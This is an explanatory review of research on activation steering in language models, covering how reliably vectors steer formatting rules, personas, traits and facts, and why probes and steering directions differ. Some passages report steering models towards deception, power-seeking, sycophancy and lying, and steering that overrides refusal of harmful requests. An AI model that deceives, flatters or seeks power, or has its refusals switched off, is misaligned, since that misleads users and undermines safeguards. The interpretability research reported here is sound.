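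Suppose steering towards sarcasm works at 15 of the 45 strengths and steering towards capitals works at three. Their success rates would be 33% and 7%, even though a researcher who chose the best strength could steer towards both. The rates therefore partly measure how wide the range of strengths that work is for each concept. A concept with a wide range is easier to steer in practice, but a rate of 12% for low-level concepts doesn't mean that steering towards them fails 88% of the time when someone has tuned the strength.

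### Why formatting rules may be hard to steer

Some of ASTEER's low-level targets are hard because they must be met exactly. If the target is exactly three bullet points, an answer with four is wrong. The researchers say they kept some targets that seemed impossible, including this one, to predict failures as well as successes.

Ordinary steering is also poorly suited to such rules because it adds the same vector αv at every token. This can keep a text formal throughout, but the vector doesn't change after the third bullet point, so the model has to do the counting itself. Several other low-level targets, such as opening with "Let me" or ending with a question, apply at only one place in the answer, but the vector acts on every other sentence too.

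Whether a concept applies to the whole text can't fully explain how easy it is to steer. Double spacing and capital letters are both formatting rules that apply throughout, but in Bas and Novak's tests, steering worked for double spacing, while for capital letters it often did worse than prompting the model.

The judge may make the difference between levels look larger than it is. An answer must meet an exact rule to count as having five bullet points, while a few encouraging phrases may be enough to count as the persona of a motivational coach. In ASTEER, the judge's labels agreed strongly with those of three people on 600 outputs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows the judge applied the criteria much as people did, but the criteria could still be stricter for formatting.

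### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak also arranged their 50 behaviours from surface form to complex identities, but steering didn't become steadily easier or harder along the scale. These are the average scores that they give for how strongly each kind of behaviour showed in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
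| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by separating dispositions from knowledge. A disposition, such as being agreeable, affects how the model says something, and adding a constant vector can change that. Impersonating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life and work. They argue that a vector can shift the style of an answer without supplying those facts.

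This explanation fits the public figures, but it is less certain for archetypes and professions. Steering towards "doctor" scored far below prompting in Bas and Novak's tests. ASTEER's professional personas specify a style, such as "careful, qualified, safety-aware" for a doctor, so a model could match the doctor persona without much medical knowledge. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered a model of the same size towards experts far more successfully after changing how they extracted their vectors. Some of Bas and Novak's failures may therefore come from using the same extraction method and layer for every vector.

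Steering scored high on personality traits, but across all the behaviours it also made replies less coherent and less relevant to the question. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that the researchers prompted instead. A reply can be extremely agreeable without answering the question, and ASTEER would count that reply as a failure. This is one reason why the 90.8 in one study and the 27% in the other don't conflict.

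Misalignment behaviours were among those that improved most when Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting. The score for hallucination rose by more than 60 points, and power-seeking and sycophancy also improved strongly. But the category's average score was only 1.9 points higher with steering than with prompting the same model, so other behaviours must have gained little or got worse, as psychopathy did. A large gain can also mean that prompting worked badly, since models often resist instructions to mislead people.

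### A conflict within the results

Bas and Novak also describe the same categories in a way that is hard to reconcile with these averages. When they varied steering strength from 1 to 20, persona archetypes and formatting cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner.

The paper doesn't specify whether the averages in the table cover all steering strengths or only the best ones. If they cover all strengths, personality traits would be unlikely to average 90.8 if they faded early. If they cover only the best strengths, archetypes should have scored higher than personality traits, not 23.7 points lower. Public figures did worst on both accounts, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other categories.

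If formatting cues can score very high at the right steering strength, as Bas and Novak's peak scores indicate, their low success rates in ASTEER may be partly because only a narrow range of strengths works. The comparison is only suggestive, because the peak scores ignore coherence and the two studies used different formatting rules.

### Reconciling the results for words and behaviours

Concreteness and level of abstraction are different properties, so none of these results shows that steering towards concrete things is harder than steering towards abstract ideas. ASTEER's "low-level" concepts are formatting rules. Its "high-level" concepts include mentioning cooking, music or a particular country, much of which is concrete in Brysbaert's sense, but also mentioning mathematics, which is much more abstract. The success rate for high-level concepts averages over all of these, along with personas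 and ways of framing an answer.

The results on words and on behaviours can therefore both be correct. A model might name "garlic" more easily than "skepticism" and still be easier to steer towards a skeptical tone than towards writing exactly three bullet points.

Even the difference between ASTEER's levels may have causes other than abstraction, such as how much of the text has to change. Mentioning music takes one word, while writing in capitals affects nearly every word. But the amount of change doesn't consistently follow the levels. Using the word "key" twice is a low-level target that requires little change, and a consistent persona can affect the whole answer.

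Frequency may also matter, but rarity is unlikely to explain why formatting as a whole did badly, because bold text, headings and numbered lists are common in chat models' answers. Common formats could look harder than they are because ASTEER doesn't test a format on prompts where the model already uses it, which leaves the prompts for which that format comes less naturally. The same rule applies at every level and could lower the score of any concept that models often show without steering.

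A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the concept. Researchers could steer a model to mention each of several hundred nouns, half concrete and half abstract, matched for frequency. They could report the success rate at each concept's best steering strength separately from the range of strengths that worked. Any gap between the concrete and abstract nouns would be much better evidence about concreteness than a comparison between bullet points and personas.

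## Whether a concept has the same direction in every context

A concept may have different directions in different texts. Humour in an answer about taxes could change a model's activations differently from humour in an answer about cats, and deception covers acts as different as bluffing and flattery. A researcher who steers with a difference of means assumes that the direction is the same in every text. If it isn't, one vector has to represent every version of the concept.

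### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose a researcher takes two pairs of texts and computes the difference in activations between the texts in each pair. If both differences are (2, 0), their average is also (2, 0), which matches both exactly. If the differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which lies 45 degrees from each and has a length of about 1.4 instead of 2. If they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is zero, so adding it to the model's activations has no effect.

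Averaging still works when the examples agree only roughly. Each difference reflects both the concept and details of its own text, and averaging tends to cancel those details and keep what the examples share. The average fits individual contexts poorly when the concept's own direction varies between them.

Joschka Braun measured this cancellation in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues tested. For each dataset, Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. The ratio is 1 when every difference points the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable.

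If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, a ratio of 2 would put a typical difference about 60 degrees from the steering vector, and a ratio of 4 would put it at about 76 degrees. So even the best vectors fit individual examples only loosely. The lengths varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones, so Braun attributes the failures to inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent length.

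### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether measurements like this can predict how well steering will work. Using Llama 2 7B Chat, they built a vector for each of the 36 behaviours from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Depending on the dataset, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of questions.

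One of their predictors was agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other was separation. To measure it, they placed each activation at its position along the steering direction and compared the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of activations with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are the corresponding standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

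Steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals on datasets with more agreement or more separation, and these rank correlations were statistically significant. Agreement and separation also rose together, so it is unclear from the 36 datasets which matters more.

The method may explain part of the link with the size of the effect. The researchers added each vector at its natural length. When a dataset's examples disagree, they partly cancel out and make the vector shorter, so those datasets got a weaker push. This doesn't easily explain the reversals, because a longer vector would mostly magnify both good and bad effects.

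The similarity between vectors for the same behaviour is a limited guide to how well they steer. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well on average. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard with the others.

Some of these prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. According to the thesis, these instructions made the differences agree much more, so ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set for most datasets, but steering did not become more reliable. A likely reason is that an identical instruction adds the same shift to every difference, whether or not that shift affects the answer. However, the test questions had no instructions, which may have put these vectors at a disadvantage.

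Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045). They scored whole written answers, while Braun and colleagues measured the gap between two answer options and built their vectors from activations at those same options. A vector that separates the two options can therefore affect that gap fairly directly. In free writing, groups of texts can be well separated because they differ in length or vocabulary, which may have little to do with what makes a model express a behaviour.

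*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers another explanation, which is that separation measures how far apart the groups are along the steering direction but not whether the vector also pushes towards other concepts. This would explain the null result, but not why separation predicted steering on the multiple-choice datasets. Both results would make sense if separation predicted steering on those datasets only because it was correlated with agreement there. Measuring agreement for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours would test this.

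Separation also depends on how the direction is chosen. Braun trained linear classifiers on 1,000 activations per dataset, and the classifiers separated the activations without overlap even for the least steerable behaviours. But each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can separate 1,000 training examples under almost any labelling. The clean separation is therefore weak evidence that these behaviours have a clear direction.

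### Disagreement between instructions and between questions

Differences can point in different directions because the researcher's instructions are inconsistent or because the concept changes with the question. Robertson and colleagues designed a measurement to distinguish these causes. They wrote definitions of 20 concepts, including hedging, evil, and a habit of bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Using every pair with every question gave 500 differences for each concept at each layer.

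They scaled each difference to a length of 1 and computed four quantities:

- **Alignment (A):** the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences.
- **Agreement within a question (γ):** the average over pairs that share a question but come from different instructions.
- **Agreement across questions (λ):** the average over pairs that come from different questions.
- **Granularity (G):** γ divided by A.

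If γ is low, different instructions give different directions even for the same question, and better instructions might help. If γ is high and λ is low, the instructions give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

Suppose there are two questions with two instruction pairs each, which gives four differences. Both differences for the first question point right, and both for the second point up. Of the six possible pairs of differences, the two that share a question have a similarity of 1, and the other four have a similarity of 0. So γ = 1, λ = 0, A = 2/6 = 1/3 and G = 3. The average of the four differences is 45 degrees from each of them.

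If the angle between the questions is only 30 degrees, the four cross-question pairs have a similarity of 0.87. Alignment rises to 0.91 and granularity falls to 1.10. The average lies 15 degrees from each difference, so it is a much better compromise.

A low G doesn't guarantee a single direction, because granularity shows where the disagreement comes from rather than how much there is. Suppose instead that one instruction pair gives a difference pointing right for both questions, and the other gives a difference pointing up for both. Then γ = 0 and G = 0, but A is still 1/3 and the average is still 45 degrees from every difference.

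This matters for the real data because half of the concepts had a granularity below 1 on Gemma 3 27B. The concept of making up facts had the lowest granularity, 0.73, and two of its five instruction pairs pointed away from the other three.

The highest value for any concept and model was 1.30. With 100 questions and perfect agreement within each one, that would correspond to an angle of about 40 degrees between questions. The turning Robertson and colleagues observed is therefore closer to the 30-degree example than to the 90-degree one.

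### Searching for the layer and strength

Measuring alignment can also save time, because researchers can compute it for every layer before they try steering. Robertson and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt and found that steering tended to work best at layers where alignment was high.

Their search tries a layer and a strength, scores the model's answers to 100 questions, and uses the result to choose the next combination. When they limited the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, which they report as a 39.8% reduction. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average.

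Starting the search in the middle layers might save nearly as much. On Gemma 3 27B, which has more than 60 layers, 18 of the 20 best vectors came from layers 28 to 39. The comparison was with a search over all layers, so it doesn't show how much better using alignment to choose layers is than starting in the middle.

Considering only the 15 layers with the highest alignment at the end of the prompt noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma-2-2B, this excluded the best layers, 24 and 25, and the score fell by 9.1 points. The steering vectors came from activations averaged over the model's answers, and for this concept, alignment during the answer ranked the layers very differently from alignment at the end of the prompt. Where the rankings differed like this, adding the 15 layers with the highest alignment during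 the answer reduced the number of combinations with noticeably lower scores from eight to four.

### What granularity predicts

Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (r = 0.44) and to reach lower best scores (r = −0.46). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each (r² = 0.19 and 0.21). Both correlations pool all three models, but differences in how easy the models were to steer don't fully explain the lower scores, because granularity and the published best scores are also negatively correlated within each model (rank correlations of about −0.38 to −0.51).

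The following examples show granularity, then the best score out of 100:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.90, 89.1 | 0.83, 91.3 | 1.05, 90.3 |
| Moralizing | 0.89, 86.1 | 0.95, 91.0 | 1.01, 86.0 |
| Self-deprecation | 1.06, 57.2 | 1.01, 76.2 | 1.04, 62.6 |
| Themes of darkness | 1.14, 79.1 | 1.09, 87.0 | 1.23, 81.7 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.20, 61.4 | 1.06, 81.9 | 1.20, 66.1 |
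| Evil | 1.18, 55.3 | 1.02, 79.8 | 1.19, 59.9 |

Darkness had the highest granularity of the 20 concepts on the Llama model, but steering toward it still scored 81.7. Self-deprecation scored far lower with a granularity near 1, partly because the score includes coherence, and the judge rated self-deprecating answers incoherent even when they came from prompting. On Gemma 3 27B, steering toward self-deprecation scored low but still did better than prompting, which averaged 68.4.

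Robertson and colleagues say that specific concepts tend to have high granularity and abstract ones low granularity. The Golden Gate Bridge and moralizing fit this pattern, but mentioning encryption, a quite specific habit, had the second-lowest granularity on Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether a usable direction usually exists

The results on Gemma 3 27B support Robertson and colleagues' claim that a useful vector usually exists but takes a lot of searching to find. For 18 of the 20 concepts, the best vector scored higher than the average prompt or came within two points of it. The search chose each vector using the same 100 questions used for its final score. This favours steering somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

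Results were weaker on the other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.3 70B, where 13 of the 40 best scores were below 70. A fluent answer with no trace of the concept would score about 50, since it would get nearly full marks for coherence and none for the concept. Evil scored lowest on both models, at 55.3 and 59.9, which may be partly due to their training to refuse harmful requests.

Better averaging recovers some of the loss. Suppose nine differences have a length of 1 and point right, while a tenth has a length of 10 and points up. Their ordinary average is (0.9, 1.0), 48 degrees away from the nine. Scaling every difference to a length of 1 before averaging gives (0.9, 0.1), 6 degrees away. On Gemma 3 27B, this scaling raised the score for the Golden Gate Bridge concept by 6.5 points, because a few of that concept's differences were about ten times as long as the rest. This was the largest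 gain from any change to the averaging, and most gains were far smaller.

In the paper's appendix, Robertson and colleagues estimate that 42% of the variation in direction comes from the question, 16% from the instructions, and 42% from particular combinations of the two. For eight concepts, they tried three other ways of building a vector. The best improved the average score by 0.1 points, and the worst lowered it by 18.8. They conclude that no single vector can remove the effect of the question. Three attempts are too few to establish that, but the conclusion is more pessimistic than the paper's main argument and fits poorly with its claim that the main obstacle is the effort of searching.

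Braun's thesis concludes nearly the opposite, that many behaviours are too complex for any single direction. But Braun steered at one layer and mostly at one strength, so a single vector might work for some of those behaviours at another layer or strength. The evidence fits a position between the two views. A single vector can usually push a model some way towards a concept, and searching finds the best compromise, but its quality depends on the concept and the model.

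### Interference between concepts

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* gives a different reason for uneven results. For any one prompt, let r be the activation behind the model's ordinary answer and r′ the activation behind a fluent answer that expresses the concept. The most suitable push for that prompt is the difference between them, which the researchers call the central axis. Changing one thing about a text usually changes others, so they treat this difference as a sum over many concepts:

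r′ − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is how much that concept changes.

Suppose the directions are (1, 1) for humour, (1, −1) for rudeness and (1, 0) for informality. If the funny answer to a prompt adds one part humour and one part rudeness, their vertical parts cancel. The axis for that prompt is then (2, 0), which is the direction of informality. A steering vector averaged from other prompts will miss this axis slightly. Vectors of (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are both 14 degrees from it, but the first leans towards humour, the target, and the second leans towards rudeness.

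For another prompt, the same difference of (2, 0) might be half a part of humour, half a part of rudeness and one part of informality. A researcher who sees only the difference can't tell which mixture produced it. This ambiguity arises whenever there are more concepts than dimensions. The researchers prove that, as a result, the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to predict reliably whether the sideways part of the vector will help or hurt. On this account, steering results vary between prompts even when the vector is the best possible average.

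They tested the idea on 100 concepts from AXBENCH. In one experiment, they worked out the axis for each test prompt and shrank the part of the steering vector that was perpendicular to it. When they left more of the perpendicular part in, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. This supports the claim that the perpendicular part isn't just noise.

In another experiment, they compared prompts in pairs to test whether prompts with similar axes begin to show the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but random variation in the steering strength at which a concept first appears could produce the same result.

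The researchers also mapped the space around individual prompts, using vectors optimized to produce a chosen answer. A measure of how far the model was from that answer varied by 6.05 along the axis and 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. The sideways direction mattered on this measure, but much less than distance along the axis.

These vectors lay mostly along one line, but much of that pattern was built in because each set began as 20 copies of the same vector at different lengths. The pattern is therefore limited evidence that there is an axis. The researchers describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework because nobody can directly observe the true concept directions.

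### How many concepts fit in one space

The hypothesis depends on concepts overlapping when they outnumber a model's dimensions, but the overlap may be small. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many concepts a layer can hold if each concept adds its own direction to the activation and a linear probe can read it back.

The answer depends on how many concepts are present at once. Suppose a layer stores m concepts and any one text contains at most k of them, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If every other concept present can shift a probe's reading by at most μ, the total error is at most kμ. To keep it below ε, the overlap μ must be no more than ε/k. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, and Garg and colleagues use them to show that a number of dimensions proportional to

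k² log m

is enough, for a fixed ε. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better. Squaring the number of stored concepts only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples them. A more complex, nonlinear method of reading would need dimensions proportional only to k log(m/k).

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. If a text contains 100 concepts at full strength and their effects on a probe have random signs, the typical error is about 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish present concepts from absent ones. In the worst case, with a million stored concepts, the formula in the proof guarantees an error below 0.5 only if no more than about three are present at once. Whether interference is serious in practice therefore depends on how the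 concepts that appear together are arranged, and neither theory establishes that arrangement for a real model.

Overlapping directions don't always interfere, because the direction a concept adds to an activation can differ from the direction a probe uses to detect it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and one with weights (0, 1) does the reverse. A text about a happy cat has the activation (2, 1), and both probes correctly give 1. Garg and colleagues show that probes can tell concepts apart even when their directions are almost parallel. The hypothesis is right that overlap is unavoidable, but the resulting interference need not be large.

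Steering increases the effect of small overlaps. The calculation assumes that no concept has a strength above 1, but a researcher may add one at ten times its normal strength. An overlap of 0.02 then shifts the reading of another concept by 0.2, and thousands of other readings shift too. This could be one reason text loses coherence as steering strength rises, even when the vector points in the right direction.

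### How to tell the two explanations apart

Robertson and colleagues measure averages over 100 questions, while the cylindrical hypothesis is about single prompts, so both could be partly right. An average score of 80 might mean that every answer was fairly good, or that most were excellent and a few failed completely. Scores for each question, at each concept's best layer and strength, would distinguish these cases. If searching is the main problem, steering at those settings should work on nearly every question for concepts with high alignment. If interference is the main problem, steering should still fail on some questions, and on the same ones when researchers rebuild the vector from new examples.

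Another test would be to build separate vectors for different kinds of question. If steering fails because a concept's direction changes with context, a vector built from questions about money should work reliably on other questions about money. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, results should remain uneven even within such a group. The correlation of −0.034 suggests the cylindrical hypothesis is right, but the researchers steered at preset layers and used one vector for all of a concept's test prompts. Repeating the comparison with a vector for each group, at the best layer for each concept, would distinguish failures caused by a poorly chosen vector from those caused by interference that no choice of vector can avoid.

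## Concepts that can be read but not steered

Even a concept with much the same direction in every text can be hard to steer. A probe only has to find information in an activation, while a steering vector has to change how the rest of the model uses it. Early work on truthfulness suggested that more accurate probes made better steering vectors. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) tested this more widely in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, training probes for humour, creativity, answer quality and appropriateness as well as truthfulness. They steered four models with these directions and scored the steering by dividing the change in each concept by the loss of fluency. Better detection was clearly associated with better steering only for truthfulness, and the link was weak or absent for the other concepts.

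Appropriateness, defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, could be read but not steered. In the chat version of Llama 2, the best probes identified appropriate answers about 90% of the time. But steering with the probes' directions made models more likely to comply, or more likely to refuse, whatever the request. A steering vector shifts the model the same way for every request, so it is poorly suited to a concept that requires compliance with some requests and refusal of others.

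Steering can also work better at one layer of a model than at another, even when probes detect the concept equally well at both. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes for empathy had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 at layers 12 and 16 of a Qwen model, but steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at layer 12 and 75% at layer 16.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

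A good probe cancels out noise, partly through weights that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a concept raises the first by 1. Text length adds some amount s to both. Activations are then (s, s) without the concept and (1 + s, s) with it. Using the difference of means, (1, 0), as the probe gives scores of s and 1 + s, which overlap if s varies a lot. Probe weights of (1, −1) subtract the noise and give exactly 0 and 1. But steering by adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers its second number, which the concept never affects.

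Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the difference of means, Σ measures how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. λ controls how much of that variation w cancels. If s has variance 4 in the example, w is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). A small λ gives nearly (1, −1), and a large one gives nearly (1, 0).

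They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions, they adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes had a λ close to the average variance per dimension, which would be 4 in the example, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best steering vectors had a λ at least ten times as large, which put them much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

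The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Using the wrong direction reduced performance by varying amounts. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. In AXBENCH, linear probes matched the difference of means at detection but steered less well.

### Reading an activation through the output layer

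The difference of means can fail too, and Billa looks for the reason in the model's output layer. The logit lens takes the output step, in which the model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every token, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores at layer l = W · norm(hₗ)

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a researcher can take the activation at layer 20 and check whether "France" scores highest among roughly 256,000 tokens. Billa defines a concept's linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts that pass this test, which requires no training.

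Billa compares it with a nonlinear probe, a small network f that corrects the activation before the output step:

scores at layer l = W · norm(hₗ + f(hₗ))

The network trains on 80% of the prompts to make the right answer come first. If it succeeds where the logit lens fails, the activation contains information about the answer, but not in a form that the output layer can use directly. The probe gap is the difference between the two accuracies. These are the best results from any layer of Gemma-2-2B:

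| Kind of prompt | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Geography ("Paris is the capital of") | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

From these two measurements, Billa distinguishes three cases:

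- **Absent:** the nonlinear probe fails, so the layer doesn't yet represent the concept and no method can steer it there.
- **Present but not aligned with the output:** the nonlinear probe works and the logit lens fails. The difference of means should fail as well, though an SAE feature or a nonlinear method might succeed.
- **Aligned with the output:** the logit lens works, and so should the difference of means.

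A concept can be readable at an early layer but not steerable until a later one. A nonlinear probe recovered more than half of the geography answers by layer 7, but the logit lens didn't reach 10% until layer 22. Billa then tried to steer prompts about London towards Paris. The steering vector had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

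The geography figures need some caution because the nonlinear probe may have learned some of the answers itself instead of finding them in the activation. It has about 2.4 million adjustable weights, and there were only 564 geography prompts. Some of what the logit lens missed was also in a linear form. When Billa added a trained linear correction to the lens, its accuracy on geography at layer 22 rose from 0.26 to 0.70.

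There may be a measurement problem as well. The score of 0.28 comes from the last layer, where the logit lens should by definition give the model's own answers, but the model answered 60% of the geography prompts correctly. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently, but that wouldn't explain a mismatch between two calculations that should be identical.

### Continent and parity

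The five kinds of prompt differ in wording and in number of possible answers. Across them, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18 between steerability and accessibility, which was not statistically significant. Billa therefore wrote 25 new sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, about 22 items per answer and consistent wording. The "continent" set, for example, has the answers "Europe" and "Asia".

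For 24 of these sets, Billa compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Answers | Highest accessibility | Rise in probability | Rank of target word | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 | 3 | 112.5 |
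| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 | 1 | 117.2 |
| mammal / bird | 0.415 | 0.132 | 8 | 57.8 |
| singular / plural | 0.142 | 0.050 | 1 | 38.4 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 | 15,198 | 13.9 |
| natural / artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 |

Billa got the ranks by passing each steering vector through the output layer and sorting the tokens by score. The continent vector's target word ranked third, but the parity vector's target ranked below 15,000 other tokens, so adding more of the parity vector would mostly promote unrelated words. The parity vector was also about an eighth as long as the continent vector, and Billa added each at its natural length, so the parity steering was also much weaker.

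Accessibility alone would wrongly predict that parity can be steered in Gemma. Billa's detailed results for that model give parity an accessibility of 0.265, which is higher than for solid and liquid, a pair that steers well. Only the rank of the target word explains why steering parity fails. The introduction instead gives an accessibility of 0.02, which would correctly predict the failure, so it makes parity look like a simpler example than it is.

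Many of the sets scored close to zero on both measures, which raises the correlation. Among the 12 sets with accessibility above 0.1 on Gemma, the correlation was 0.52, too low to be statistically significant with so few sets. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the Llama model and two Qwen models.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept either. The pair "dangerous" and "safe" scored zero, although Gemma presumably represents danger in some way. The prompts for this pair may not have led the model to answer with either word.

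### Whether the measure predicts steering or restates it

Accessibility and steering success are partly the same measurement. Both depend on the output matrix W, and both concern one next word. Near the end of the model, and ignoring the rescaling step, adding the difference of means to an activation changes the scores by

Wv = W · (average activation for Asia) − W · (average activation for Europe)

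If the logit lens scores "Asia" high for Asian countries and low for European countries, then the first term is high for "Asia" and the second is low, so Wv must favour "Asia". Some of the correlation therefore follows from the arithmetic. The rest is a real finding, because later layers could have altered the vector's effect.

The measure is still useful for screening concepts with little compute. It needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt, and accessibility in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted how well steering worked in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

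Billa's scheme faces a harder test in layers where accessibility is zero, and the evidence there goes against it. The logit lens scored zero throughout the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B for all five original kinds of prompt. Yet in AXBENCH, difference of means had a higher average steering score at layer 10 of the same model than at layer 20. Robertson and colleagues likewise found most of their best vectors in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B.

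These studies steered whole answers towards topics and traits, whereas Billa tried to steer the model towards one particular next word. A vector added in the middle of the model passes through many more layers, and those layers can turn it into suitable words over the course of an answer. Low accessibility at a layer shows that the output layer can't read the concept directly from that layer, but the layers in between may still use it.

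### Concepts that no single word expresses

Honesty has no target token, because an honest answer may begin with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", depending on the question. Billa proposes measuring accessibility at each word of an answer, or for a whole set of words, but has not tested either idea systematically.

Billa did test one broader behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering worked best at the layers where the refusal direction most cleanly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.945 across eight layers. But this test used separation, which is what a probe measures, instead of the logit lens. Billa's early-layer probes showed that, for facts, good separation doesn't mean that steering will work. The refusal result therefore doesn't show that the logit lens works for behaviours.

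The words that a vector promotes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists the most likely next words under very strong steering. The words for a medical vector included "cardiovascular" and "clinical", which are plausible signs of success. Those for a lying vector included "thieves" and "truth", which a model can use without lying.

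*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied another concept without a word of its own. Liu counted an answer to a medical exam question as "overthinking" if it was wrong after long reasoning, even though the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished these answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from overthinking, but none reliably made its answers more accurate.

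In the three settings that Liu examined most closely, steering with the vectors changed 38 to 56% of the answers, but the new answers were no more likely to be right. One reason may be that the signal is largely a trace of a mistake the model has already made, so changing the signal would not undo the mistake. The main probes read the last token of a finished answer. A probe that read the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, barely distinguished overthinking from other errors (54.4%, where guessing gives 50%).

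Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. As Liu points out, correct reasoning could depend on the overthinking direction or just happen to share it.

Liu places overthinking among the concepts that are present but not aligned with the output, citing an adapted logit-lens accuracy of 58.6%. This figure is weak support because Liu got it by classifying activations along the overthinking direction itself, without using the output layer. The comparison with 81.5% also appears to mix two tasks, distinguishing overthinking from other errors and distinguishing it from correct answers.

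A small nonlinear network trained on the same examples to correct the model's activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which is better evidence that the information was usable.

A signal that can't correct errors may still help avoid them. When Liu used a related probe to discard the 40% of answers it rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, an improvement of 5.5 points.

### When steerability appears during training

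During training, a model can also learn to express a concept before steering towards it becomes effective. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Crystal, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They briefly trained each version on dialogue, steered it towards six emotions and had ChatGPT rate the emotional intensity of the output.

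Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it quickly became effective, even though the model could express anger earlier. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and were still only weakly steerable at the end of training.

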